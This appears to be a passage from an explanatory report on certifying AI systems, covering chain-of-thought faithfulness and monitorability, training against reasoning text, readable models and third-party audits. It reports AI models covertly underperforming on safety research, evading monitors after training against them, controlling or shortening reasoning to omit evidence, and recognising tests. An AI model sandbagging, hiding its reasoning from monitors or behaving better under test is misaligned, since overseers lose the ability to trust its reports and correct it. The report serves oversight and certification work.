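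Critics have reason to worry that people treat such text as an explanation of the model. In *CoT Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2025) examined 1,000 recent papers that built chain of thought into a model or dataset, and estimated that 244 treated it as a way to make the model interpretable. In medical AI, 16 of 42 papers did. A reply, *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025), argues that part of the apparent unfaithfulness is only incompleteness, because the text leaves out some of what influenced the answer. That is a fair defence of the text as a partial account, but it doesn't help the hospital's developer, who wants to show that the address had no effect because the text doesn't mention it.

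### When the task needs the text

METR suspected that the hint experiments were too easy. A model can read "the answer is A" and use it within a single forward pass, so it doesn't need to write about it. METR therefore made hints that took work to decode. One hint, hidden in a note about a code change, gave the answer as 4,002 plus the number of characters in a Latin sentence.

The questions were hard maths problems with whole-number answers that a model is very unlikely to guess. For each model, METR kept only the problems that the model had failed in all ten attempts without a hint. To see which hints needed reasoning, the researchers showed the model each hint alone and required an immediate answer. They counted a hint as needing the chain of thought if the model answered correctly at most 1% of the time. The three hints METR had copied from Anthropic's earlier test were trivial for every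 model, with correct answers at least 99% of the time.

METR examined 21,272 responses involving hints that the model needed written reasoning to use, and found only three in which the model plausibly neither showed its steps nor mentioned the hint. METR's standard is looser than Anthropic's, which requires the model to acknowledge the hint. A model that wrote out the whole calculation but claimed to have seen it in a dream would pass METR's standard, because a reader could still follow where the answer came from. Under Anthropic's standard, models weren't reliably faithful even on complex hints.

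METR also gave a second model the problem and the response, but not the hint, and asked whether the first model had used a hint. The second model correctly identified 99.3% of the responses that had used one and 96.2% of those that hadn't. It identified about 99% of the responses that used a hint even when the hint was trivial, probably because solving a hard problem without any real working looks suspicious even if the response doesn't mention the hint.

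These results are encouraging, but the experiment was unnatural in several ways. METR used an unusual prompt to make the models rely on hints. The responses with and without hints also came from different problems and prompts, so the second model may have partly detected those differences. METR says it didn't design the experiments to establish how well monitoring works in practice.

*The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) cites a later benchmark, MonitorBench, that supports the same conclusion. Monitors did worse when a planted cue mainly affected the final answer than when it shaped the intermediate reasoning.

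How much a certifier can learn from the written reasoning depends on whether the behaviour in dispute requires reasoning. METR gives the example of a model that takes a protected characteristic into account when it reviews a CV, which is simple enough that the text may not reveal it. Similarly, a model can favour one district without thinking step by step, so a thousand chains of thought that never mention the address are weak support for the hospital's claim about addresses. The text is better evidence about behaviour that takes planning, such as working around a restriction over many steps.

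Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) also rely on this argument in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a joint paper by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, the UK AI Security Institute, METR and other organisations. They call the readable reasoning of current models a new and fragile opportunity for safety, and propose monitoring it as one part of a wider strategy. This is easier to defend than the much stronger claim that the text explains the model.

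### Measuring monitorability

Monitorability is the degree to which a monitor, usually another model, can work out a given fact about a model's behaviour from what it can observe, such as the chain of thought. In *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) write that OpenAI measures monitorability instead of faithfulness because complete faithfulness is too strict a standard and difficult or impossible to measure. For example, a model doing long multiplication may skip the step 2 × 2 = 4. Its text is then incomplete and so not fully faithful, but a monitor that knows 2 × 2 = 4 can still follow it.

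The new target is useful to a hospital that plans to have a monitor check every decision. But a developer who meets it hasn't shown that the chain of thought explains how the model reached a decision, because a monitor can predict behaviour correctly from a text that leaves out the main cause.

*Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, December 2025) introduced OpenAI's method, which uses three kinds of test. In the first, researchers change something, for instance by adding a hint, and the monitor judges whether the change affected the answer. In the second, the problems have few possible solutions, and the monitor identifies which steps the model took. In the third, the monitor predicts a measurable property of the output, such as whether the model cheated on a coding task. The score, called g-mean², is essentially the share of positive cases the monitor catches multiplied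 by the share of negative cases it clears. A monitor that catches 90% of positive cases and clears 80% of negative ones scores 0.72, and one that flags everything scores 0.

Chance can distort the results of tests with hints. Suppose a model gives a certain answer in 6 of 30 tries without a hint and in 18 of 30 with it. The hint's effect is 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4, so only about 12 of the 18 answers are due to it, and a good monitor shouldn't attribute all 18 to the hint. On about half of the questions where the hint has no effect, noise will still produce a small apparent positive effect. Guan and colleagues now use 60% of the samples to decide whether an effect is real and calculate the score from the other 40%. Under their older method, monitorability had seemed to fall late in one model's training, but the decline was due to noise. A certifier who sees a trend in these scores should ask how the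 developer chose which questions to include.

### GPT-6 Astra and other models of 2026

In March 2026, OpenAI published a post titled *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good*. But its *GPT-6 Astra System Card*, published that September, reports "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability compared to previous models".

Most of the decline came from shorter reasoning. Astra often left out or weakened the evidence a monitor needed, and more often wrote nothing or almost nothing. When OpenAI compared responses of similar length, much of the gap with the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, closed, but it remained in some tests. In a set of health questions called "Patient Opinion", a planted change shifted Astra's answers, but its chain of thought contained a reason that looked independent of the change. The hospital's certifier has to worry about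 this failure. In the same test, Astra's final answers acknowledged the planted information more often than Sol's, so the auditor should search the answer as well as the reasoning.

The UK AI Security Institute tested how well Astra could solve maths competition problems without any reasoning text. The length of problem that a model can solve half the time in a single forward pass was 30.9 minutes for Astra and 3.6 minutes for Sol. Some of the problems may have been in Astra's training data, which would inflate its figure. Even so, the increase undermines any fixed rule about which tasks need reasoning text. METR's reassuring result covers hints that the 2025 models it tested couldn't decode without writing, and a newer model may decode many of the same hints without writing anything.

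OpenAI also measured controllability, a model's ability to follow instructions about the form or content of its reasoning, such as using only lowercase letters. Astra complied in 60.9% of chains of thought that were 750 to 1,250 tokens (short pieces of text) long, compared with 16.1% for Sol and 1.7% for the older GPT-5.5 Thinking. In one example, the researchers asked a history question and told the model to think about anything else. Astra wrote about sunlight on a wooden desk and then answered correctly.

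A model's strong ability to control its written reasoning doesn't show that its ordinary reasoning is misleading. Davies and Bearman treat this ability as a likely prerequisite for deliberate deception, but the model would still have to attempt to deceive. OpenAI found no sign that Astra could hide complex reasoning in unrelated text, so Astra's written reasoning remains more useful as evidence on tasks it can't do without writing that reasoning out.

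The cause of the change is unclear. OpenAI is fairly confident that it didn't significantly reward or penalise the reasoning text directly, and quite confident that the model's architecture didn't cause the rise in controllability. *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next* expresses doubt about the claim regarding architecture. Davies and Bearman mention press reports that Astra passes information through some of its layers repeatedly, which would let it reason more before writing anything, but say that OpenAI has not categorically confirmed them. Tomek Korbak, the first author of the 2025 joint paper and now a safety researcher at OpenAI, is quoted by the news site Transformer as saying that monitorability has "no good substitute now".

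In November 2026, OpenAI reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* that Astra had underperformed on some safety research without disclosing it, and that its monitors had mostly failed to detect this.

Other developers report smaller changes. According to Davies and Bearman, Google DeepMind describes Gemini 4 Argon as harder to monitor than its past models. But the company finds the model's reasoning still legible and, after accounting for length, no more controllable than Gemini 3.1 Pro's. With the best-performing prompt, Anthropic found Claude Mythos 5.1's reasoning slightly more controllable than Claude Mythos Preview's. These companies use different tests, so their figures don't support a ranking.

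Legible reasoning can still contain false claims. In a 2026 review of security incidents, Anthropic describes Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly writing that it was in a simulation, despite clear evidence that it was on the real internet. An investigator could treat these statements as evidence about what the model internally represented or what it was willing to write, but not about its actual situation.

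### Training on the reasoning text

Developers train reasoning models partly by reinforcement learning, in which a grader scores the model's attempts and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. If the grader sees the chain of thought and penalises signs of cheating, the model can improve its score by cheating less or by mentioning it less. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* cites experiments by Baker and colleagues (2025) in which training against a monitor produced reasoning that evaded it. After such training, a chain of thought with no signs of cheating is much weaker evidence that the model didn't cheat, because the developer has selected for text without those signs. Guan and colleagues write that OpenAI aims to avoid strong pressure of this kind.

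Keeping the reasoning text out of the reward signal has been difficult. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that a technical error exposed the reasoning text to the reward signal in about 8% of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview. The error also affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. An earlier error in Opus 4.6 affected fewer than 0.01% of episodes, mostly near the end of training.

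Redwood Research, a non-profit safety group, thinks inspecting 100 random grader inputs would probably have revealed the larger error. If 8% of episodes are affected, the chance that a random 100 include none is 0.92¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 4,000. The same inspection would have had at most about a 1% chance of revealing the smaller error. To catch errors that rare, Redwood suggests automatically changing only the reasoning text in many recorded episodes and checking whether the reward changes. A certifier can ask for the results of this counterfactual test of the grader without seeing the rest of the training data.

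OpenAI made a similar mistake with several models and then investigated the effects. Redwood Research examined OpenAI's evidence in *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*. The grader that saw the reasoning had scored 1.5% of the training episodes for GPT-5.4 Thinking. OpenAI showed that seeing the reasoning had no easily measured effect on the grader's scores, and that monitorability stayed fairly constant through the affected stages of training. The reviewer judged that this evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern raised by the mistake.

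The remaining concern is about rare statements. Suppose a model had mentioned a harmful goal in 0.1% of the affected episodes, and the grader had lowered the model's score only in those episodes. Training might have taught the model to stop mentioning the goal without changing its monitorability score. The reviewer puts the chance of something like this at perhaps 3%, but the public evidence doesn't rule it out. A stable average score is therefore poor evidence that a model hasn't learned to omit one particular thing.

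A promise not to grade the reasoning doesn't guarantee that it will stay informative. Redwood notes that training on final outputs can also change the reasoning, and that a new model may learn from text written by an older one whose reasoning had already become less informative. Young reports that when reinforcement learning made models exploit hints more often in Anthropic's 2025 study, their reasoning mentioned this less than 2% of the time.

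Developers can also try to train models to be easier to monitor, and *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) proposes an explicit training objective for this. If a developer does this, the certifier should ask for results from a test that played no part in training, since the model may have learned to satisfy the test used in training rather than to reveal what influenced its answer.

### Summaries and hidden reasoning

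Many customers never see the chain of thought. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), OpenAI shows users of its reasoning models only summaries. Google displays the full text in one of its developer tools but not through its API. Developers have reasons to withhold the full text. Competitors could train their own models on it, and it sometimes contains dangerous information that the final answer leaves out.

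A summary is a further explanation, and it needs its own test of faithfulness. If the model wrote "the user suggested B, so B is probably right" and the summary reads "the model compared the options", the customer can't see that the original acknowledged the hint. Young's results suggest how much a reader can lose without the full text. A keyword search found acknowledgements of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. The first figure may be too high, because a keyword can match a passage that mentions the hint and rejects it, but the gap is large. Summaries can also be missing altogether, as up to 80% were on long simulated cybersecurity tasks during the UK institute's tests of Astra.

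The hospital's certifier should therefore find out which text the developer's evidence came from. If the developer ran hint tests on the full reasoning but staff will see only summaries, the results don't cover what the staff see. Someone with access to both can check a random sample of summaries against the originals, including cases with a planted influence.

### What the developer should disclose

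Davies and Bearman recommend the disclosures in the first five rows of the table. The last row follows from the accidents that Redwood Research describes.

| Ask the developer for | Why a certifier needs it |
|---|---|
| Access to the full reasoning text, and relevant details of the model's architecture | Shows whether the text exists and whether the model can do complex work without it; allows others to repeat the remaining tests |
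| A legibility rating from 0 to 4, calibrated against human ratings | Shows whether a person can follow the text, though not whether it is true |
| Results from planted hints, cuts and errors, and paraphrases, before and after the final stages of training | Covers the three kinds of unfaithfulness and shows whether training made them worse |
| The share of harmful behaviour that the monitor missed, and any differences between the tested monitor and the one in use | Shows whether the monitoring works in the system under certification |
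| The monitor's performance with actions only, reasoning only, and both | Shows how much the reasoning text adds |
| The share of training episodes in which a grader could see the reasoning, and how the developer checked | Shows whether the developer may have trained the model to write reassuring text |

Davies and Bearman compared public disclosures up to mid-October 2026 and found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each fully reported only the fifth item and partly reported the first four. The companies mostly ran their own tests and used different definitions. Davies and Bearman want qualified outsiders to have confidential access to the full text, as METR did in early 2026, when several developers gave it the raw reasoning of their internal models for a risk assessment.

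A small company that builds a referral tool on one of these models probably won't get such access. It can still plant changes in its own letters and record whether the marks change and whether the displayed reasons mention the planted changes. If it sees only summaries of the reasoning, it should limit its claim to those summaries. It also has to repeat the tests if the supplier replaces the model.

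## Choosing between explanations, simpler models and direct tests

A certifier who can't get a trustworthy explanation may not need one, because the developer could replace the model with one that people can read, or the certifier could test the claim being certified directly. Some researchers would ban unreadable models wherever a readable one works as well, while others think good test results are enough. A third group wants evidence of what happens inside the model before anyone certifies it.

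### Using a readable model instead

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) makes the best-known case for readable models. Rudin calls a model a black box if it is secret or too complicated for anyone to understand. The explanation of a black box is usually a second, readable model that imitates its predictions. If the two models always agreed, the readable one could replace the black box. If they agree on 90% of cases, the explanation is wrong about the other 10%, and a reader can't tell whether a given case is one of them. Rudin concludes that people should make high-stakes decisions with models that are readable from the start.

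Rudin's main example is predicting whether someone will be arrested again. The CORELS algorithm, trained on Florida data, produced a model that consists of only three rules. It predicts an arrest within two years if the person is a man aged 18 to 20, is aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, or has more than three previous offences. COMPAS, the commercial score that Tan and colleagues audited, needs more than 130 pieces of information and had similar error rates.

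CORELS searches for the list of rules that minimises:

share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

With λ = 0.01, the algorithm adds a rule only if the rule reduces the error by at least one percentage point. Such searches can be extremely slow, but this one took less than a minute.

Short models also leave less room for clerical mistakes. If clerks get 1% of entries wrong, the chance of at least one error in 130 entries is 1 − 0.99¹³⁰, or about 73%. For the three facts that the CORELS rules use, the chance is about 3%.

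COMPAS is a fairly weak benchmark because experts designed it by hand. Matching its accuracy doesn't show that three rules can match the best machine-learning model, although Rudin reports that readable and standard methods have been about equally accurate at predicting reoffending.

The argument about perfect explanations also applies only to explanations that stand in for the whole model. A certifier often wants only a much narrower claim, such as "the address never affects the mark", which could be true of every letter but isn't enough to sort them. A perfect copy isn't always an improvement, since the exact trees that Vidal and colleagues made from random forests were often harder to read than the forests.

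### What readability costs in accuracy

Rudin calls it a myth that readable models are necessarily less accurate. The evidence for Rudin's view is strongest for tables of meaningful features, such as age and income. In a project to predict electrical failures in New York, different algorithms run on the same data differed in performance by at most 1%. Interpreting the results was a much more useful way to improve predictions than changing the algorithm, because it revealed errors in the data and false assumptions about how the data arose.

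Referral letters are free text, where making a model readable may reduce its accuracy more. Kenny and Shah (2024), in *Regulation of Language Models With Interpretability*, used BERT to read descriptions of car accidents and decide whether the insured driver was liable, partly liable or not liable. An expert chose eight concepts for the decision, such as the other driver taking no defensive action, and two outside firms labelled them in 2,000 statements.

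Kenny and Shah's readable version averages BERT's vectors for the marked examples of each concept. It compares every sentence of a new statement with these averages and keeps the best match for each concept. It then combines the matches using weights whose signs the expert fixed in advance, so evidence that the insured driver was at fault cannot lower the score for "liable".

Accuracy fell by 7.9 percentage points on the insurance data and by 6.8 points on a public set of beer reviews, an average loss of 7.3 points. Other versions of the insurance model help show where the loss came from.

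| Model | Accuracy on liability | How often the right concept ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| Original BERT | 68.7% | Not applicable |
| Concepts the model learned for itself, sentences read in context | 69.0% | 12.3% |
| Expert's concepts, sentences read in context | 66.3% | 19.8% |
| Expert's concepts, each sentence read alone | 60.8% | 45.9% |

Comparing sentences with a few concepts did not by itself lower accuracy. But the concepts the model learned on its own matched the expert's about as often as a random guess among eight would, so that version is hard to call readable. Accuracy fell when Kenny and Shah required the expert's concepts, and fell further when BERT processed each sentence separately.

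Even the last version ranked the right concept first less than half the time, although the two firms agreed with each other on only 61.2% of labels. Some of the concepts are also very broad. An auditor who sees the concept "insured vehicle liable", for example, can't tell whether the model relied on a red light or on something it shouldn't have used.

Eight insurance adjusters tried the system in a pilot study. They averaged 110 seconds per statement with it and 123 without it, a small difference given the uncertainty in both figures. Kenny and Shah didn't give them the original BERT for comparison, so the pilot can't show whether readability made up for the lost accuracy.

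Deploying a distilled student can also reduce performance, as it did for Farooq and Iqbal's drones in 2026. These results don't establish how much performance is generally lost in exchange for readability, so the certifier needs a figure for the specific system being certified.

Rudin suggests that, for certain high-stakes decisions, the law could forbid a black box whenever a readable model performs equally well. A milder rule would only require developers to report how accurate readable methods are at the same task. A certifier can already ask for that information.

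The comparison has to count the errors that matter separately from overall accuracy. Suppose the hospital tests two models on 10,000 letters, 500 of them urgent. The black box misses 15 urgent letters and the readable model misses 35, and they do equally well on routine letters. Their overall accuracy differs by 0.2 percentage points, but the readable model misses more than twice as many urgent letters.

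### Relying on tested performance

The philosopher Alex John London argues in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019) that accuracy can matter more than explanation in medicine. One standard for justification he describes requires a system or the expert using it to show how a finding rests on causal knowledge of the subject. Medicine often can't meet this standard itself. For decades, doctors prescribed aspirin because they could see that it relieved pain, though no one knew how. Ghassemi and colleagues (2021) similarly recommended rigorous validation instead of mandatory explanations.

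Explanations can also do harm. *To explain or not to explain?* cites experimental evidence that they may not make people more likely to follow a system's predictions, and may make wrong predictions harder to recognise. Doctors may mistake a correlation in an explanation for a cause.

*In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* replies that even approximate explanations can make clinicians and AI more accurate together. Both effects seem possible, depending on the system and its users. A developer who claims the benefit should demonstrate it in a trial with the staff who will use the system.

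In *The virtues of interpretable medical AI*, Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022) point out that clinicians may prefer an interpretable system to a more accurate black box. This gives designers a practical reason to build interpretable systems, since patients don't benefit from an accurate model that staff ignore.

A more serious problem for the performance-first position is that a model can do well in tests by using a pattern that won't hold elsewhere. Rudin describes a neural network that relied on the word "portable" in X-ray images, which indicated the type of equipment rather than anything about the patient's body. Such a network could score well in tests with the same equipment, then become less accurate at a hospital with different machines. Testing at several hospitals might reveal the drop, and an explanation might help engineers find the cause.

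An explanation can't make up for poor performance. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* describes how people often turn to explanations to restore confidence in models that have become unreliable on new data or for some groups of patients. In that situation, the certifier should ask for new test results.

Relying on performance also requires someone to keep measuring it. *The Open-Box Fallacy* (Konrad, Adam and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of 692 AI medical devices approved in the United States. Only 62 (9.0%) had a documented prospective study to monitor the device after release. Rare failures are another difficulty, as they were in the bank's postcode tests.

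How much this matters depends partly on whether a person checks the output. Blackman's 2025 review of the medical debate finds a compelling case against black boxes that act autonomously, but not against every system that lacks an explanation. If a nurse reads every letter, the hospital has some protection against errors the tests missed.

### Requiring evidence from inside the model

Another weakness of behavioural tests is that a model may recognise them. Konrad and colleagues cite an experiment in which Gemini 2.5 Pro tried to distinguish records of tests from records of real use. Given one of each, it would rank them correctly about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. A model that can tell them apart might behave well only during tests.

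Sengupta, Seth and Sankarapu (2025), in *Interpretability as Alignment*, want certifiers, insurers and buyers to have evidence of how a model works internally. They propose designing models for inspection, with separable parts and permanent records that link outputs to the parts that produced them. An auditor could change one of those parts and check whether the output changes as the developer predicted, which would be much better evidence than a heat map.

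Their proposal is mostly a plan, and they recommend trying it first on medium-sized open models. They acknowledge that current methods don't scale to the largest models and that several explanations may fit the same behaviour. They also warn of "explanation theater", in which a convincing explanation fails when examined closely. A certifier who required such evidence today would probably have to refuse most large models or accept poor evidence. The authors work at Lexsi Labs and cite their own tracing tool, so they may have a commercial interest in the requirement.

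Vinuesa, Brunton and Mengaldo (2026), in *Explainable AI*, want certification to move from "trust by performance" to "trust by understanding", by which they mean combining performance tests with explanations. Engineers would check explanations against known physics and test whether they stay stable under unusual conditions. They would treat inconsistent explanations as a warning that the model is uncertain.

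This is most promising in fields such as aerodynamics, where engineers know a good deal about what should affect the result. No comparable law determines which words make a referral letter urgent. Even in aerodynamics, an explanation can agree with physics and still be unfaithful. Vinuesa and colleagues accept that explanations can be illusory and need rigorous validation.

Internal evidence can also give a false impression of behaviour. Konrad and colleagues cite a clinical experiment in which hazards were detected from a model's internal values at a rate 53 percentage points higher than the model responded to them in its output. A certifier who saw only the internal result would have greatly overestimated how well the model dealt with hazards.

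### Internal evidence as one source among several

Konrad and colleagues think internal evidence can reveal faults that tests miss, and that it is plausibly the most direct sign of a hidden goal. They object to making it the decisive condition for using a system, which they call the "open-box fallacy". Hospitals let surgeons operate without a theory of how each surgeon's brain works, relying instead on exams, supervised practice, records of outcomes and the power to withdraw a licence. The comparison is helpful but imperfect, because a fault in one model can recur in every hospital that uses it, whereas surgeons make different mistakes from one another.

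One proposal would authorise each use of a model separately. It cites an experiment in which AI improved consultants' work on many tasks but made them 19 percentage points less likely to solve another task correctly. The evidence for each use would combine findings about the model's internals, behavioural tests, independent review, and input from experts and affected people.

They also propose a reporting standard called Verification Coverage. It gives a deployment a 1 or a 0 for each of six safeguards: a defined area of use, a way to check outputs, monitoring after release, a named accountable party, a way for people to appeal, and conditions set in advance for withdrawing the system. The overall result is the lowest of the six:

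VC = min(v₁, v₂, v₃, v₄, v₅, v₆)

If the hospital has everything except monitoring, its average is 0.83 but its result is 0. It can't use the system until it adds monitoring, however good the research on the model's internals is.

This rule prevents a common kind of evasion, but a score of 1 shows only that a safeguard exists and that someone judged its documentation sufficient. Konrad and colleagues haven't tested whether deployments with full scores cause less harm. The score also doesn't establish specific claims, such as the one about addresses.

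*Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* (Friedman and Duede, 2026) offers more practical advice for specific claims, although it is about whether language models have beliefs and desires rather than certification. Friedman and Duede want researchers to start with behaviour in varied conditions, then look inside the model for the causes of that behaviour. They note that studying an ostrich feather by itself would hardly lead anyone to discover flight. They also describe a classifier that seemed to detect from a model's internal values whether a statement was true. It was trained on affirmative sentences and failed on negated ones.

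Friedman and Duede recommend severe tests, which a false claim would almost certainly fail. The 300 postcode swaps at the bank were a fairly severe test of the claim that such swaps change fewer than 1% of decisions. They were a poor test of the claim that swaps change fewer than 0.1% of decisions, because a model for which they change exactly 0.1% would pass about 74% of the time.

They also suggest varying the model's standing instructions, prompts, available tools and earlier conversation. Auditors could easily overlook the earlier conversation, but in experiments by Geng and colleagues, models changed their stated views and choices after reading documents or debating a question. A certifier should therefore test a chatbot late in long conversations as well as at the start. Friedman and Duede accept that good behaviour in one context may not carry over to another, so a certificate based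 on such tests should name the contexts tested.

### Finding a fault and ruling one out

Fresz, Göbels and colleagues interviewed 15 experts from or living in Germany, Austria or Switzerland for *The Contribution of XAI for the Safe Development and Certification of AI* (2024). All considered transparency important for developing safe AI. Several had used explanation methods successfully, for example to find errors in an image system and bias in a text system. Other projects failed because the explanations were too complicated for their users.

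The experts expected less from these methods in certification. Eight predicted a medium impact, three low to medium, three low, and one medium to high. Those who had used explanations successfully were especially likely to want them in certification, usually as a small part of the evidence. Sceptics thought the methods weren't robust or comprehensive enough, or that performance thresholds would matter more. The researchers recruited the experts through their own networks, so the counts don't represent the whole profession.

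The experts' answers differ between development and certification because a developer can benefit from finding one fault, whereas a certifier needs grounds for believing that no serious fault remains. Suppose 20% of models have a certain fault, and an explanation method gives a warning for 60% of the faulty models and 10% of the sound ones. Out of 100 models, it flags 12 faulty ones and 8 sound ones. A warning raises the chance of the fault from 20% to 60%, which is very useful to a developer who can investigate further. Of the 80 models without a warning, 8 have the fault, so a certifier who relied on the method alone would be accepting a 10% chance of it.

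Two interviewees also pointed out that certifiers currently check whether a manufacturer's evidence meets a standard's requirements, and generally assume that the evidence is correct. But a developer can supply a false explanation in good faith, so certifiers would have to examine how the developer produced it. They would need expertise in explanation methods as well as in certification.

Some interviewees put more hope in formal verification, which proves that a system has a specific property. Fresz and colleagues note that these methods often scale poorly to real neural networks. Konrad and colleagues add that a proof is decisive only within the formal system its authors specified. For example, a proof that small changes to an image can't alter a model's answer doesn't show that the answer is right.

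### Which method to use for each claim

A single system may need several kinds of evidence because its assurance case will contain several kinds of claim. Explanations are often most useful for choosing what to test, provided they make predictions that a test could prove wrong, which is Lee and colleagues' standard.

| Claim | Main evidence | When to add or use something else |
|---|---|---|
| The system is accurate enough for a stated use | Behavioural tests on realistic cases, with separate results for important groups | Use explanations to look for shortcuts, and keep testing after release |
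| An input has little effect on the output | Behavioural tests that change the input and anything closely related to it | If the input must never have a direct effect, block it and prove from the design that it can't reach the output |
| Certain inputs led to a particular decision | An explanation, confirmed by changing those inputs | Use a readable model if every decision needs an exact reason |
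| The system follows a stated rule | A readable model that makes the actual decisions | If the readable model is too inaccurate, use a transparent copy and limit the claim to cases where it closely matches the original |
| A particular mechanism produces the behaviour | Intervention on the internals of the version under certification | If the requirement concerns only outputs, drop this claim and test the outputs |
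| A specified failure can't happen | Formal proof about the deployed system, with its assumptions stated | If a proof isn't feasible, use behavioural tests and claim only an upper limit on the failure rate |
| The system will work in unfamiliar conditions | Behavioural tests across widely varied conditions | Add interventions on internals to predict where it will fail, and exclude untested conditions that pose a serious risk |
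| The model doesn't behave better during tests than in real use | Tests that closely resemble real use, followed by monitoring | Add interventions on internals, and restrict what the model can do without supervision if doubts remain |
| Staff can use the output correctly | Trials with those staff, with and without explanations | Remove explanations that make wrong outputs harder to spot |

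## Writing the assurance argument

Once a certifier knows what evidence each claim needs, the developer usually produces that evidence and writes the argument connecting it to the claim. The developer knows the model best but also has the strongest interest in getting it certified.

### When the developer picks the method

*The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna et al., 2022) reports interviews with data scientists about conflicting explanations and compares six explanation methods on four datasets. One of its measures, feature agreement, is the share of top features that two explanations have in common. Suppose one method ranks income, debt, postcode and length of employment highest for a loan application, and another ranks income, debt, savings and age highest. They share two of four features, so their agreement is 0.5, and only the first includes the postcode.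 The study found that the methods often disagreed and that practitioners had no established way to choose between them.

A bank that doesn't want the postcode to appear in its explanation can keep generating explanations until one omits it. Suppose the postcode does affect the model's decisions, and each explanation has a 10% chance of leaving it out. Six methods with five settings each give 30 explanations. If these were independent, the chance that at least one omits the postcode would be 1 − 0.9³⁰, or about 96%. Explanations of the same model aren't independent, so the real figure would be lower, but the bank wouldn't have to tamper with anything. It might not even realise it was selecting a favourable explanation, because an engineer who didn't expect to see the postcode could suspect the settings in good faith and change them.

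*Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt et al., 2022) argues that this conflict can't be resolved when the person giving the explanation and the person receiving it have opposed interests. An engineer debugging a model wants the most informative explanation, but a bank that has refused someone a loan may not. Post-hoc methods leave the bank many choices, and there is usually no correct explanation to compare the result with, so the applicant can't show that the bank chose badly. The paper concludes that such explanations can't deliver the transparency the law is meant to provide, and that other mechanisms often serve the law's aims better.

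They seem right about the applicant, who gets one explanation and can't examine the model. A certifier can remove much of the bank's freedom by fixing the explanation method in advance, as with any other test, and by running it on applications that the bank didn't select. The certifier needs access to the system to do this.

### What an auditor needs to see

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes several kinds of access. With black-box access, an auditor can only send inputs and read outputs. White-box access adds the weights, internal values and gradients, and lets the auditor retrain the model. Outside-the-box access covers the material around the model, such as its documentation, code, training data and the developer's test results. Casper and colleagues think a rigorous audit needs more than black-box access. They point out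 that a developer can grant white-box access without giving away the weights, for example by having auditors work on a secure site.

For the explanations discussed here, the minimum varies.

| Explanation | Access needed to test it | What the auditor can't check with less |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | White-box | Whether the weights are genuine, and whether changing them changes the output |
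| Transparent copy | The copy, a realistic set of inputs and permission to query the original many times | How the original treats cases missing from the developer's data |
| Reason written after the answer | Black-box, with the exact prompt and model version in use | Whether the reason changes when the input does |
| Chain of thought | Black-box with the full reasoning text, plus training records | What a summary left out, and whether training rewarded reassuring text |

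Some auditors now get far more than this. In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR their models' raw reasoning and non-public information about how they used and monitored AI, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). In October, Anthropic began giving a METR team "employee-like access", as it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026).

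The public may not see everything the auditor saw. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose these redactions, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers still have to trust METR's judgement about the redacted evidence, much of which had several plausible interpretations.

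Evaluators' independence is another problem. Anthropic wants its evaluators to hold no equity in the company they evaluate and not to depend on it financially or operationally. These conditions are sensible, but evaluators who need a developer's permission for any access have a reason to stay on good terms with it, even if it pays them nothing. A legal right of access would weaken that incentive.

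### Proposals in Britain and the United States

The UK government wants a larger market for assurance. Its 2025 roadmap counts more than 524 companies in the UK market, which contributed about £1.01 billion to the economy in 2024. It suggests this contribution could exceed £18.8 billion by 2035 if the country removes barriers to AI adoption. Third-party firms make up a small part of the market. More of them would give developers a choice of auditor, but this helps only if developers can't choose the most lenient one.

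The American proposals are more varied. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) covers state and federal legislation, executive action and proposals from industry. Some proposals would require independent audits of particular uses, and others would create private "independent verification organizations" that certify models against specific claims. Others would set up a single testing body, require government approval before release, or place outside assessors inside AI companies. Companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, including Anthropic, have pledged to work with external auditors or evaluators.

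Only some of these schemes would examine a claim like the bank's. An organisation that certifies specific claims could, but a body that tests a general-purpose model before its release probably couldn't, because the effect of a postcode depends on how a particular bank uses the model.

The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed scheme can also protect companies more than the public. It cites a 2021 New York City law that requires audits of AI hiring tools but appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much.

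In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) worries that companies don't yet make structured, standardised safety claims that an outsider could cleanly verify or refute, so talk of auditing them may be premature. Cotra is writing about the risk that people lose control of AI, which researchers have no settled way to measure. The bank has an easier task because it can make a claim that a single changed decision would refute.

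### What to record

An auditor who can't repeat a test has to take the developer's word for the result. For each explanation, the developer should therefore record:

- the exact version of the model, including the code that prepares its inputs and any standing prompt;
- the inputs, and how the developer selected them;
- the explanation method and all its settings, including whatever it substitutes for a removed input;
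- the random seeds;
- every test the developer ran, including those the explanation failed.

Developers are most likely to leave out failed tests. An explanation that passed its only test is much better evidence than an explanation that passed one test out of 30, but the two look identical if the developer reports only the pass.

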